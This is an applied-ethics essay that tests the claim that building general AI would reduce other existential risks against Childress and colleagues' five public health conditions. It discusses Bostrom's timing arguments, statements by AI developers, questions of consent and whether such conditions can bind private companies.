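# Childress and colleagues' five conditions for justified infringement, applied to building general AI

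## What the five conditions say

Public health ethics is the branch of applied ethics that studies measures to protect the health of whole populations, such as quarantine, compulsory vaccination, disease registries and screening. These measures often help many people by restricting or burdening some of them, and much of the field concerns when that is acceptable. In *Public Health Ethics*, Childress, Faden and colleagues (2002) proposed five conditions that a measure should meet before its public health benefits may override values such as liberty or justice. The conditions are effectiveness, proportionality, necessity, least infringement and public justification.

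The paper never mentions artificial intelligence, but its conditions fit an argument for building general AI, meaning an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Some people who favour building such a system concede that it might cause a catastrophe, but hold that building it is still right because it would lower existential risks (risks of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects) from other sources. They too propose to burden or endanger people in order to protect them.

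### The paper and its setting

James Childress, the lead author, was already known for *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, a standard textbook on medical ethics that he wrote with Tom Beauchamp. His nine co-authors were Ruth Faden, Ruth Gaare, Lawrence Gostin, Jeffrey Kahn, Richard Bonnie, Nancy Kass, Anna Mastroianni, Jonathan Moreno and Phillip Nieburg. Gostin had published a book on public health law in 2000, and Kass had published an ethical framework for public health in 2001.

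Childress and colleagues saw a gap in the theory of public health ethics. People in public health had long argued over particular cases but had left many of the field's concepts and boundaries undefined. Medical ethics could not simply fill the gap, because it centres on the doctor and the patient, while public health acts on populations and often through government. The ten authors offered what they called a rough map, limited to the United States, with its traditions and constitutional law, and said they were not proposing a universal ethic.

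The paper begins by defining public health and separating three meanings of "public". It then lists the relevant moral considerations, proposes the five conditions and applies them to screening programmes. The later parts discuss public accountability, paternalism and the relation between health and human rights.

### Nine considerations, none of them absolute

The authors start from what they call general moral considerations: values, principles or rules that count for or against a policy. They gathered these partly by looking at the moral appeals that public health officials make when they defend their decisions. There are nine:

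- producing benefits;
- avoiding, preventing and removing harms;
- achieving the best balance of benefits over harms and other costs, which the authors call utility;
- sharing benefits and burdens fairly, and letting the public, including the people affected, take part in decisions;
- respecting people's own choices and their liberty to act on them;
- protecting privacy and confidentiality;
- keeping promises and commitments;
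- disclosing information and speaking truthfully;
- building and maintaining trust.

Each of the nine can conflict with another and may sometimes have to give way. Philosophers call such a duty a *prima facie* duty. The term comes from the British philosopher W. D. Ross, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) treats it as the most innovative element of his theory. The University of Colorado's *Ross' Theory of Prima Facie Duties* gives Ross's 1930 definition, which says that an act is a prima facie duty if, because it is of a certain kind, such as keeping a promise, it would be a duty outright were it not also of some other morally significant kind.

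Suppose a health officer has promised a patient confidentiality and then learns that the patient's infection endangers a housemate. Warning the housemate may well be right, but the promise still counts in favour of disclosing as little as possible, and the officer still owes the patient an explanation. Much of the 2002 framework rests on this idea that a duty keeps some force even when it is overridden. Childress had worked with duties of this kind before. The four principles in his textbook with Beauchamp (autonomy, beneficence, avoiding harm, and justice) are also binding but not absolute, and they are unranked, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Theory and Bioethics* explains.

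Childress and colleagues weigh the nine considerations case by case rather than ranking them once and for all, because the weight of each depends on context. A promise, for example, may matter more in one setting than in another. They consider a rule that always puts public health ahead of privacy and another that always puts individual liberty ahead of public health, and find neither plausible. They suspect that any plausible rule would work by defining the values so narrowly that they rarely conflicted.

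Applying a consideration also requires working out its scope. Respect for autonomy often means asking for informed consent, but the authors think it does not require consent in every public health setting.

### The conflict and the five tests

The five conditions apply when the goals of public health, namely benefit, the prevention of harm, and utility, conflict with other commitments such as liberty, privacy and justice. *An overview of ethical frameworks in public health* (ten Have, de Beaufort and colleagues, 2010) accordingly divides the nine considerations into three that express public health's goals and six that those goals may sometimes override. The conditions do not cover other conflicts among the nine. For example, a state that keeps a disease registry gives up some privacy to distribute treatment more fairly, and a government with a fixed health budget may have to choose between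 vaccination and treatment, each supported by a different idea of justice.

An act infringes a consideration if it goes against it, whether or not the act is right overall. Childress and colleagues call their five tests for an infringing measure "justificatory conditions".

The first condition, effectiveness, requires proponents to show that infringing a moral consideration "will probably protect public health". They don't have to prove in advance that a policy will succeed, but a policy with little chance of reaching its goal fails this condition, however good the goal is.

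Proportionality also requires proponents to show that "the probable public health benefits outweigh the infringed general moral considerations". They must weigh all of a policy's benefits against all of its bad consequences and any breach of autonomy or privacy.

A policy can pass both of these tests and still be unnecessary. Because it infringes a moral consideration, there is "a strong moral reason to seek an alternative strategy" that is less troubling. In the paper's tuberculosis example, rewards for finishing treatment take priority over detention if all else is equal, and those who want to detain patients bear the burden of moral proof.

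Least infringement governs how officials carry out a measure that has met the earlier conditions. They should "seek to minimize the infringement of general moral considerations", which means choosing the least restrictive option when liberty is at stake and the least intrusive when privacy is. If they must break confidentiality, they should release only the information needed, and only to the people who need it. Childress and colleagues accept that this condition may be only a corollary of necessity, and Allen and Selgelid argue in *Necessity and least infringement conditions in public health ethics* (2017) that the two are logically equivalent.

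Under the public justification condition, officials who infringe a moral consideration have a responsibility "to explain and justify that infringement, whenever possible, to the relevant parties", including the people it affects. When government acts, its reasons must be ones that citizens could in principle accept. Childress and colleagues base this requirement partly on respect for citizens as equals and partly on the need for trust and accountability.

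### The screening example

The paper applies the conditions to screening for disease. A programme may be universal or selective, and voluntary or mandatory, which gives four basic types. The conditions favour selective programmes over universal ones, and voluntary programmes over mandatory ones, provided that the milder version would achieve the goal.

Screening the whole of society for HIV does not meet the five conditions, even when voluntary. Mandatory screening of donated blood, organs, sperm and ova easily meets them. Screening individuals may meet them where those individuals can expose others to bodily fluids and the others cannot protect themselves.

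The disputed case was mandatory testing of pregnant women, which some people called for even before an effective treatment existed, especially in so-called high-risk communities. Opponents defeated these proposals with arguments from autonomy, privacy and justice, and the authors judged that the proposals met none of the five conditions.

Childress and colleagues do not go through the failures one by one, but a 1995 guideline from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention makes some of them easy to reconstruct. *U.S. Public Health Service Recommendations for Human Immunodeficiency Virus Counseling* says that the early strategies for protecting a child from its mother's infection were limited to avoiding pregnancy or breastfeeding. If a woman was already pregnant, a compulsory test could therefore do little for the child, and it could do her real harm. Studies of women with an HIV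 diagnosis reported abandonment, lost relationships, severe psychological reactions and domestic violence at rates between 4% and 13%. Some people also feared that women would avoid prenatal care if they did not see the test as voluntary.

The evidence changed in February 1994, when the US National Institutes of Health announced interim results from a trial of zidovudine, also known as AZT. Researchers gave the drug to one group of infected women during pregnancy and labour, and to their newborns, while a second group received a placebo. In the placebo group 25.5% of the infants became infected, compared with 8.3% in the zidovudine group, or about one fewer infection for every six mothers on the drug. The only adverse effect after 18 months of follow-up was mild anaemia in the infants, which cleared up without therapy.

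A positive test was now useful. Childress and colleagues say the weight of the argument shifted towards screening "of some type", and the debate turned to which type. Utility and efficiency favoured mandatory testing in high-risk communities, while liberty, privacy and justice favoured a voluntary test for every pregnant woman.

The US Public Health Service chose voluntary, universal testing in 1995, partly for a practical reason. Its guidelines had aimed testing at women with known risk factors since 1985, and in some studies that approach missed between 50% and 70% of infected women. Under the framework, a selective programme is preferable only if it would achieve its purpose. This one did not, so universal testing was the better choice by the framework's own standards.

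Voluntary testing then worked rather well. CDC's *Revised Recommendations for HIV Screening of Pregnant Women* report that doctors diagnosed 83% fewer cases of AIDS acquired from the mother in 1999 than in the peak year of 1992, when there were 907. An estimated 280 to 370 infants a year were still being born with HIV. The agency responded in 2001 by making the test simpler and more routine while keeping the woman's right to refuse. Both guidelines predate the five conditions, so neither applies them, but their reasoning is similar.

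New evidence can therefore change a verdict. The zidovudine trial greatly strengthened the case for mandatory testing on effectiveness and proportionality, without requiring anyone to value liberty or privacy less. But it did not show that mandatory testing met the remaining conditions. Testing was now worthwhile, but it did not have to be compulsory, and the later success of voluntary testing made compulsion harder to defend. New evidence could likewise change a verdict on general AI in either direction.

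### How the conditions work together

Allen and Selgelid read the framework as requiring a measure to satisfy all five conditions, so that strength on one cannot make up for failure on another. Childress and colleagues' own phrasing is softer, since they offer the conditions to help decide whether public health warrants overriding another value in a particular case. But the stricter reading fits how they use the conditions, because they write that a screening programme may fail in light of one or more of them.

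The conditions do not yield answers mechanically, and Childress and colleagues do not believe that anyone could write an algorithm to resolve every conflict among moral considerations. Two officials might accept all five conditions, agree on every fact about a programme, and still disagree about proportionality because one of them gives more weight to privacy. The framework separates the points on which a proposal can fail, so the officials can at least tell whether they disagree about a fact, an alternative or how much weight a consideration deserves.

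Effectiveness and proportionality alone would amount to something close to a utilitarian test, which judges a policy solely by the balance of its good and bad effects. The other three conditions, necessity, least infringement and public justification, require decision-makers to weigh other moral considerations even when a policy's benefits outweigh its harms. In a note, Childress and colleagues call necessity probably the most controversial of the five and admit that some of the ten authors found the word too strong. Whatever it is called, they explain, the condition is there to rule out "a purely utilitarian strategy" that would stop after the first two tests.

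*Ethical implications of economic compensation for voluntary medical male circumcision* (2022) applies the conditions to paying men to undergo circumcision, which lowers their risk of HIV. Even if payment raises uptake and the benefits outweigh the moral concerns, a health service must still check, before paying, that no less troubling method would work equally well.

Childress and colleagues note that their conditions resemble strict scrutiny in US constitutional law. Under that test, a government that burdens a fundamental liberty must show that it has a compelling interest, that its methods are strictly necessary, and that it has chosen the least restrictive alternative.

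Some other frameworks for public health ethics, including two of the six that ten Have and colleagues compared, give no criteria for handling a clash of values. Recent papers have adopted some or all of the five conditions. *Articulating the need to minimize moral incursions in research* (2025) applies least infringement to the ethics of life sciences research, and Sun, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Operational criteria for the ethical justification of wastewater surveillance*, apply all five to testing sewage for pathogens.

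Sun and her co-authors, drawing on the ethicists Grill and Dawson, caution that an analyst who accepts a health goal without reflection will tend to see every other value as a constraint on reaching it, and so will lean towards going ahead. They therefore insist that running no surveillance at all must remain a legitimate outcome. The danger is at least as great with general AI. Lowering existential risk is about as large a goal as anyone could name, and a person who starts from it may ask how to build the technology without ever asking whether to build it.

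## The claim that general AI would reduce other existential risks

The protective argument for building general AI has four premises, though few of the people who use it state them all:

1. Humanity faces a background hazard, which is a yearly probability of existential catastrophe from sources other than AI, such as engineered pathogens, nuclear war and other dangerous technologies.
2. Well-aligned general AI, meaning a system that reliably does what people want of it, would lower that hazard.
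3. The reduction outweighs the one-off AI risk, which is the probability that the arrival of general AI itself causes an existential catastrophe, along with any other wrongs involved in building it.
4. No less troubling route would lower the hazard as well.

The conclusion is that building general AI is warranted. This is the risk-reduction claim.

The effectiveness condition applies to the first two premises. General AI can protect people very little if the background hazard is tiny, and not at all if it would not lower the hazard, however large. The second premise is about well-aligned AI, but a developer (a company building the most capable AI systems with general AI as its aim) can only offer AI that it has tried to align. Childress and colleagues ask whether a measure will probably protect people, so the test should include the chance that alignment fails.

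Proportionality tests the third premise, which compares a yearly risk with a one-time risk. If the background hazard were 0.1% a year (an illustrative figure), it would add up to about 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years. If general AI would remove that hazard entirely, taking a one-time AI risk of 20% would look foolish over a century but might look sensible over a thousand years.

The necessity condition tests the fourth premise, but no premise addresses least infringement or public justification. Someone could therefore accept all four premises and still object that a particular developer is building too carelessly, or that it has never explained itself to the people it endangers. Under the five conditions, the premises show at most that some way of building general AI could be acceptable.

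### Bostrom's argument of 2003

In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early version of the claim in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He was writing about superintelligence, which is much more capable than general AI because it vastly outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. The difference mattered little to him because he thought the step from human-level AI to superintelligence might take days rather than years.

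He predicts that if superintelligence is feasible, somebody will probably develop it sooner or later, so humanity will have to face the risk at some point. A superintelligence could then help with other existential risks, such as the use of advanced nanotechnology in war or terrorism. Developing superintelligence first may spare humanity that danger, whereas if nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive it without a superintelligence's help and then face the risk from superintelligence as well. He concludes that the way to minimise overall risk seems to be to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

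Bostrom's argument is easier to follow with some notation that he does not use. Let *a* be the chance of surviving the arrival of superintelligence and *n* the chance of surviving nanotechnology without its help. If superintelligence comes first, and we assume it removes the nanotechnology risk completely, humanity survives both with probability *a*. If nanotechnology comes first, the probability is *n* × *a*, which cannot be higher. Superintelligence should therefore come first even if *a* is very low.

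That result depends heavily on the opening prediction that superintelligence arrives in either case, because its risk then cancels out of the comparison. If humanity can decline to build superintelligence at all, the comparison is between *a* and *n*, and the size of the AI risk becomes decisive.

The argument also works only if *a* is the same whenever superintelligence arrives. Suppose *n* is 0.9, and *a* is 0.8 today but would be 0.9 after some decades of safety research. Going ahead now gives a 0.8 chance of survival and waiting gives 0.81 (0.9 × 0.9), so waiting is slightly better even though humanity must then face nanotechnology without superintelligence's help. Bostrom's call for great care partly answers this objection, but care takes time, and he does not explain how to weigh it against speed.

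Bostrom argued in 2003 that if superintelligence is coming anyway, it is safer for it to come earlier than later. The bolder risk-reduction claim is that people who could refrain from building general AI would still be right to build it.

### The surgery analogy

More than twenty years later, Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, did consider the option of never building it. Some critics liken developing such systems to Russian roulette, but Bostrom prefers to compare it to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". In his example, a patient with advanced coronary artery disease can expect to live several more months without a bypass operation, with a small but rising daily risk of death. The operation carries a much higher risk of immediate death but offers many healthier years if it succeeds. Whether and when to operate depends partly on the patient's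 tolerance for risk and whether a more skilful surgeon is likely to become available.

The fatal condition in this analogy is mainly ordinary death. Bostrom notes that 170,000 people die every day from ageing, disease and other causes, and he expects superintelligence to bring cures and rejuvenation. He also thinks other existential risks are likely to grow as new technologies emerge, and that an aligned superintelligence could help to avoid wars and counter new bioweapons. But in his models he takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. He leaves for future work the impersonal view, which also counts possible future generations and makes existential risk central. His willingness to accept even high probabilities of catastrophe therefore rests on longer lives for people now living, so it lends little support to premise 3.

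A 2021 model by Binder, as summarised by Bostrom, covers the trade-off that premise 3 describes. Delay lets background risk build up, but it also gives safety work time to reduce a one-off risk from superintelligence. The best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. Before that point, waiting another year reduces the overall risk.

The surgery analogy can also mislead about who is dying. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban on advanced AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Bostrom replies that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". Barring great advances in medicine, everyone now alive will die, but humanity outlives its members because they have children. Nuclear weapons or engineered pathogens might one day kill everyone, but the argument that they might has to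 rest on evidence about those dangers, not on the number of people who die of ageing each day.

Bostrom's heart patient decides only about their own surgery, but a few developers building general AI would be deciding for everyone, including people who would have refused. Their choice is closer to compulsory vaccination than to a private decision between patient and surgeon.

### Three claims that resemble it

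People often confuse the risk-reduction claim with other arguments for building general AI, such as the prediction that it will cure diseases. Cures would be a great benefit, and if the prediction is right, people will die in each year of delay whom AI could have saved. Under the proportionality condition, those lives count as forgone benefits, meaning the good lost when an effective measure comes late or never. But heart disease and cancer do not threaten humanity with extinction, and a system could cure both without reducing the danger of nuclear war. Cheap energy and economic growth don't support the risk-reduction claim either, unless someone shows that they make war or some other catastrophe less likely.

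Another argument is that someone will build general AI anyway. This is a prediction about other developers, and it has no bearing on whether general AI would improve humanity's chances. It is also hard to combine with the risk-reduction claim, because if others would build general AI anyway, its protective benefits would arrive along with its dangers. A developer who dismisses the risk as inevitable therefore cannot take credit for all of the protection, only for the difference that its own participation makes.

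A developer may well be right that its participation makes things safer because it is more careful than its rivals, but this does not establish that building general AI lowers existential risk overall. Suppose that existential risk from other sources over the next century is 5%, and that general AI would cut it to 3%. Suppose also that building general AI creates a one-off existential risk of 10% if the developer is careless and 5% if it is careful. The total risk is then about 13% with the careless developer and 8% with the careful one, compared with 5% if nobody builds general AI.

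### What developers have said

In public statements, developers mostly make one of these related claims. None of the statements discussed here includes all four premises, so the numbered argument is a reconstruction, and some developers might not accept it as their own.

The newest statements date from 30 November 2026. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, its chief executive and president, write that "it is imperative to continue building smarter AI". They say that AI is already speeding up scientific discovery, enabling new businesses, helping to find treatments and strengthening national security, including defence against cyber threats. Only the last of these concerns protection from a danger, and protecting a country from hackers does not amount to protecting humanity from extinction. They also want limits on superintelligence. In an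 accompanying statement quoted by Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Altman wrote that these limits could rise as confidence in safety measures increases and human abilities grow.

On the same day, Dario Amodei (2026) explained in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* why he had founded Anthropic, the company he runs. He believed that by building carefully and setting an example, it could "reduce the overall risk from AI" compared with a world without Anthropic. This careful-builder claim concerns only the risk from AI. So does his further claim that well-directed AI systems are likely to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. He considers a pause infeasible, and also undesirable because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe AI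 is possible. If Anthropic came to believe that safe AI was impossible, he writes, it would stop.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts AI's great potential more than he argues for it. The complaint is fair for premise 2, because Amodei's opening case for building AI offers little to answer a reader who doubts that AI would make the world safer from pathogens or nuclear weapons.

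Earlier statements from 2026 also focus on benefits. In October Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told the *Wall Street Journal* that the most effective way to win public acceptance of AI was to have it cure major diseases, according to 程 (2026) in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*. In September Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, speed up economic growth and bring a renaissance of democracy. He warned that refusing to build it would deprive humanity of these benefits or leave AI to authoritarian powers, which combines the first of the neighbouring claims with the second. In January Amodei (2026) came a little closer to other existential risks in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he included "global peace" among the areas in which AI could bring enormous advances. Peace would presumably lower the risk of nuclear war,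 but listing it as a benefit is not an argument that AI would bring it about.

In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Altman looked forward to faster science, higher productivity and abundant energy, but again made no claim about existential risk. Hassabis came closest to the full claim in a TIME interview (Perrigo, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*). He said he would be very worried about society if he did not know that something as transformative as AI was coming. "It's almost like the cavalry," he added. "I think we need the cavalry today."

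His remarks contain versions of three of the premises. He sees serious present dangers, expects AI to relieve them, and doubts that anything except more technology would work against climate change, since he does not expect collective action to come quickly enough. He also calls limited resources a major source of conflict, which AI might ease by making energy almost free. But the problems he names are disease, energy and climate, and he does not say that AI would make extinction less likely.

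Premise 3 is missing, although Hassabis says that benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm. When Perrigo asked him how likely AI systems were to seek power and escape human control, he replied that "we don't know enough about it yet to actually quantify the risk". If he was right, nobody could then show that the protection AI might offer was worth the danger.

People who are optimistic about AI often defend it on grounds other than its potential to reduce other existential risks. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the arguments about AI risk that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and early 2026. Of 209 conclusions about existential risk, 87 were optimistic. The main arguments for them were that no credible path led to superintelligence in the near term and that AI lacks dangerous drives because it is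 a product of human design rather than evolution. Progress in 2026 has made the first argument much harder to maintain. Both arguments are reasons to think the one-off AI risk is low, but not to expect that AI would lower the other risks.

When optimists and pessimists in the study contradicted each other about existential risk, about two-thirds of their root disagreements concerned causes or forecasts, and only 11% concerned values. One podcast is a narrow sample, but most of the dispute over the risk-reduction claim may likewise be about how large the various risks are and how general AI would affect them, before anyone has to decide how much a given infringement matters.

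## Whether the conditions can bind an AI developer

Childress and colleagues wrote their conditions for public health agents, many of whom are government officials with legal powers and a duty to protect health. An AI developer is a private company, so its defenders could accept all five conditions for public health and still argue that none applies to it, much as the rules for police interrogations do not apply to job interviews.

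### Three meanings of "public"

Childress and colleagues give the word "public" three meanings. The numerical public is the population that a measure targets, counting each person as one. Officials need this idea to add up benefits, and it raises questions of justice, such as how to compare longer lives with healthier ones. The political public is what people do together through government and its agencies. Government can tax, regulate and coerce, and it owes citizens reasons when it does. The communal public broadly covers social and community action, including privately funded work outside government.

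Childress and colleagues write that people who act outside government "often have greater freedom to undertake public health interventions" because they do not have to justify themselves to the political public. But they must still respect autonomy, liberty and privacy, and disclose their conflicts of interest.

For a developer of general AI, the numerical public is all of humanity, but that describes the people the developer affects, not the developer itself. The political public does not describe the developer either, since the developer holds no office and no police powers. The communal public comes closest, because Childress and colleagues count private organisations as part of public health systems. The fit is still loose, because a company that sells a product on behalf of its investors is not obviously a community acting together.

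The extra freedom of private groups would not help a developer much anyway. A charity can open a free clinic without a public vote because anyone who dislikes it can stay away. If the charity put an experimental drug into a city's water supply, hardly anyone would think private funding excused it. Building general AI is more like putting the drug in the water, because nobody can stay away from the risk.

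### How a developer differs from a health department

A health department acts under laws that an elected legislature can change, and courts can review its decisions. An AI developer has no such mandate, which troubles some people in the industry. Joe Carlsmith left the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy for Anthropic to help design the character of its AI model, Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025), speaking only for himself, gave a double-digit probability that the technology such companies are building would destroy humanity's future. He thinks private companies should never have the power to expose everyone alive to such a danger. In a footnote, he says that ideally no single government or multilateral project would have it either, though he is less sure that this is achievable.

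Developers also stand to profit. Carlsmith planned to accept Anthropic shares and acknowledged the conflict of interest, because staff with influence lose money when they put safety ahead of commercial success, and could lose a lot if the company dropped out of the race. The risk-reduction claim can still be true despite the profit motive, just as vaccines work even though their manufacturers make money from them. But a vaccine manufacturer does not decide whether vaccination is compulsory, while a developer that relies on the risk-reduction claim to justify its own decision both argues for that decision and judges whether it is justified.

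Childress and colleagues have a similar worry about health officials, who may slip into "rationalization and bad faith" to avoid the demands of autonomy. They suggest consistency across cases as a safeguard, particularly when motives are mixed. A developer could test its own consistency by considering whether it would let a biotechnology company release a self-spreading vaccine, without asking anyone, on the same reasoning and at the same odds.

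General AI also differs from ordinary health measures in that it could kill everyone it is meant to protect. A vaccine may have a rare but fatal side effect, but the population survives and benefits. Extinction would leave no one to benefit. A 1% chance of killing all eight billion people has the same expected toll as the certain death of 80 million, but in the second case the survivors could still benefit from the measure. The framework can account for this danger, because proponents must include it when they estimate whether the measure will probably protect people and whether its benefits outweigh its harms.

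If general AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to undo the harm or revise the decision to build it. Health agencies, by contrast, can change a policy that goes wrong, as American officials did with HIV testing in pregnancy. Childress and colleagues rely partly on this ability to correct mistakes. They accept US states trying different approaches, provided each is morally acceptable, and they cite with approval a procedure that lets people challenge decisions and get them revised.

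In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) finds a precedent for this kind of gamble in the first test of an atomic bomb. Physicists on the Manhattan Project could not quite rule out that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Three of them studied the question and judged ignition very unlikely, but ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable". The project went ahead with the test in July 1945. Those in charge worked for a government, so a public mandate does not by itself ensure that people treat an irreversible risk with enough care. Irreversibility also means that an AI developer could not learn from the worst mistake, so it would have to meet the conditions before it builds.

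The last difference is that a general AI built in California would endanger people in every country, while Childress and colleagues confine their discussion to the United States. Some of their tests do have international counterparts. The Siracusa Principles, a United Nations document on when states may limit human rights, require a restriction to respond to a pressing need, to be proportionate to its aim and to be no more restrictive than the aim requires. Allen and Selgelid caution that these requirements differ from the 2002 conditions of necessity and least infringement, but they are similar enough that such tests are hard to dismiss as peculiar to the United States.

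Public justification is harder to apply to an AI developer. The 2002 paper ties the government's duty to justify itself publicly to the social contract of a liberal, pluralistic democracy. A farmer in Kenya has no social contract with a Californian company and no vote in the country that regulates it. But the general duty to explain an infringement to the people it affects doesn't depend on a social contract, so it would cover the farmer.

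### What building general AI infringes

The 2002 framework counts preventing harm among the goals of public health, so the risk that general AI kills people already counts against the lives it might save. Treating the same risk as an infringement of people's right not to be killed would count those deaths twice. Applying the framework therefore requires a separate account of what the developer infringes.

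Building general AI most plainly infringes respect for autonomy. Even if nobody died and pandemics and nuclear war became less likely, the developer would have exposed everyone to a serious risk that they did not agree to take. A surgeon who operates without permission similarly wrongs the patient even if the operation succeeds. Building general AI infringes public participation almost as plainly, because a few companies would have made the decision for everyone.

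Whether the risks and benefits would be distributed fairly depends more on the facts. Everyone would bear the risk of extinction, while shareholders and the richest countries would probably receive the early gains. If the main benefit were protection from other catastrophes, everyone would share in it and the complaint of unfairness would be weaker, but people who gained nothing else would still bear the same risk as people who also became rich.

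A developer that played down the danger would infringe honesty and trust, while one that described it candidly might infringe neither. The candid developer would still infringe autonomy, because telling people about a risk is not the same as getting their agreement to it.

The 2002 condition of least infringement covers all the general moral considerations, so a measure can infringe several of them without restricting anyone's movements. A developer could reply that it doesn't detain people or force them to use its products, which would be a good reply if the framework protected only liberty. Some people who apply the framework have read it that way. Allen and Selgelid criticise the bioethicist David Resnik for defining least infringement as the least restriction of freedom when he assessed bans on trans fats.

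### How much consent matters

Häggström begins with a taxi driver who sees a canal bridge starting to lift and asks his passengers, a family, whether he should try to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car, and any sane family would decline. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman of OpenAI, who in August 2025 was about to decide whether to release a new model, GPT-5. He acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because nobody knew the probability of disaster from GPT-5 and because the possible benefits were far greater than five minutes. But the driver at least asked his passengers, while Altman had asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives might be at stake.

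Häggström does not conclude that developers need everyone's informed consent, although this would seem to follow. His reason is a difficulty he takes from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. If each person may veto a project that affects them, no project that affects many people can go ahead, and most of the technological progress that made societies rich would have been impossible. If some people cannot veto a project that affects them, they cannot opt out, and Hansson thinks "informed consent" is then the wrong name for what they have given.

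Häggström therefore thinks that the medical idea of consent is a poor fit for large engineering projects. He asks instead for collective consent through democratic means. This would require election campaigns centred on AI risk and voters who understand the subject, and in August 2025 he saw neither.

His position is consistent with the 2002 framework, in which respect for autonomy does not always require individual consent. A city may fluoridate its water over some residents' objections, but those objections still count, and the city owes the residents reasons and a fair decision procedure. Likewise, the lack of consent from eight billion people does not by itself rule out building general AI, but a developer must justify proceeding without it.

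A developer might try to show that the infringement is slight by pointing out that people impose risks on each other all the time without asking. Häggström agrees, and notes that even crossing a street has some minute chance of setting off a global catastrophe. This reply works for minute risks, so it depends on how large the AI risk is, which the proportionality condition addresses. A developer could also say that people consent by using its products, but someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe has not agreed to a chance of extinction, and people who never use AI face the same chance.

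The most interesting reply is that people would consent if they understood the stakes. Doctors reason this way when an unconscious patient needs an emergency operation, but they do so because the patient cannot answer, and most of the people whom general AI would endanger can. Collective consent also has gaps, since a vote in one country cannot bind the citizens of another and young children cannot vote anywhere. These gaps hardly justify asking nobody, and are a reason to ask more widely.

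### The person society may restrain

The risk-reduction claim presents the developer as a kind of health officer who protects the population. The 2002 paper's discussion of paternalism suggests a less flattering role. There, Childress and colleagues sort risky actions by whether they are voluntary and by who is mainly harmed. An action is voluntary if the person taking it is competent, adequately informed and free of controlling influences. The table below adds what they say about intervention to the four boxes of their chart.

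| | Harm falls mainly on the person acting | Harm falls mainly on others |
|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary** | Intervention is strong paternalism and very hard to justify | Society may intervene, with coercion if need be, against serious risk |
| **Non-voluntary** | Intervention is weak paternalism, if paternalism at all, and easy to justify | Society may intervene, with coercion if need be, against serious risk |

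The chart draws on John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*. For Mill, conduct concerns others when it affects them adversely and directly, without "their free, voluntary, and undeceived consent and participation". If competent adults agree to run a risk, as a mountain guide's clients do, the person who exposes them to it does not belong in the chart's right-hand column.

A developer that knowingly builds a system with a serious chance of killing everyone, without their consent, belongs in the upper right-hand box. The developer is like a traveller with a dangerous infection who boards a crowded train, and a government that stopped the developer would be acting as the public health agent. The government would have to show that its measure, whether a licence or a ban, met the five conditions, because the developer's liberty counts too.

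The philosopher T. M. Wilkinson has defended self-defence as a distinctive justification for public health measures, and he finds no significant limit to it where the people who pose a danger are not responsible for their condition. If society may restrain a blameless infected person, then an AI developer's good intentions do not exempt it from restraint either.

The developer's best answer is that the chart leaves out people who endanger others in order to protect them. Firefighters sometimes burn a strip of land to stop a larger fire, and nobody regards them as arsonists. This is a fair point, and if general AI really would lower the total risk to humanity, that is a strong reason for society not to intervene. But firefighters have authority to start such fires and are accountable if they spread. A landowner who set one against his neighbours' wishes, sure that he was saving the valley,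 could reasonably expect them to stop him and ask for his evidence. Childress and colleagues also require the harm to others to be significant enough to warrant overriding liberty, so this argument would not apply to a developer whose system posed only a trivial danger.

### A more general logic

The best reason to think the five conditions apply to a company is that they are not specific to public health. Childress defended a similar list in *Just-War Theories* in 1978, long before the public health paper. The traditional criteria for a just war include legitimate authority, a just cause, right intention, an announcement of intention, last resort, a reasonable hope of success, proportionality and just conduct. Childress wanted to know why writers on civil disobedience and economic boycotts had arrived at much the same tests.

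Theologians have explained the resemblance between the criteria for war and for civil disobedience in different ways. Paul Ramsey, among others, attributed it to the use of force in both, and James Luther Adams to their departure from normal procedures. Childress gives a broader explanation. He says such criteria appear "whenever we face conflicting obligations or duties", because anyone who sacrifices one obligation to fulfil another has to answer whether there is a good cause and a reasonable hope of achieving it, whether the probable good outweighs the evil, and whether another course could avoid the sacrifice. He says that people, "as individuals or members of institutions", have a duty not to injure others, and that anyone who tries to justify injuring or killing bears a heavy burden of proof.

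The 2002 conditions largely match those on the older list. Proportionality appears on both. Effectiveness corresponds to a reasonable hope of success, necessity to last resort, and least infringement to just conduct. Public justification corresponds more loosely to the announcement of intention. Childress and colleagues also note that the textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* contains another version of their conditions, for medicine. Tests that work for armies, protesters, doctors and health departments can probably work for a technology company.

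The five conditions do not separately list legitimate authority or right intention, probably because a health department normally has legal authority and a public purpose already, so Childress and colleagues could take both for granted. An AI developer lacks a mandate and stands to profit, so neither can be assumed. The five conditions are therefore, if anything, too lenient when applied to a company.

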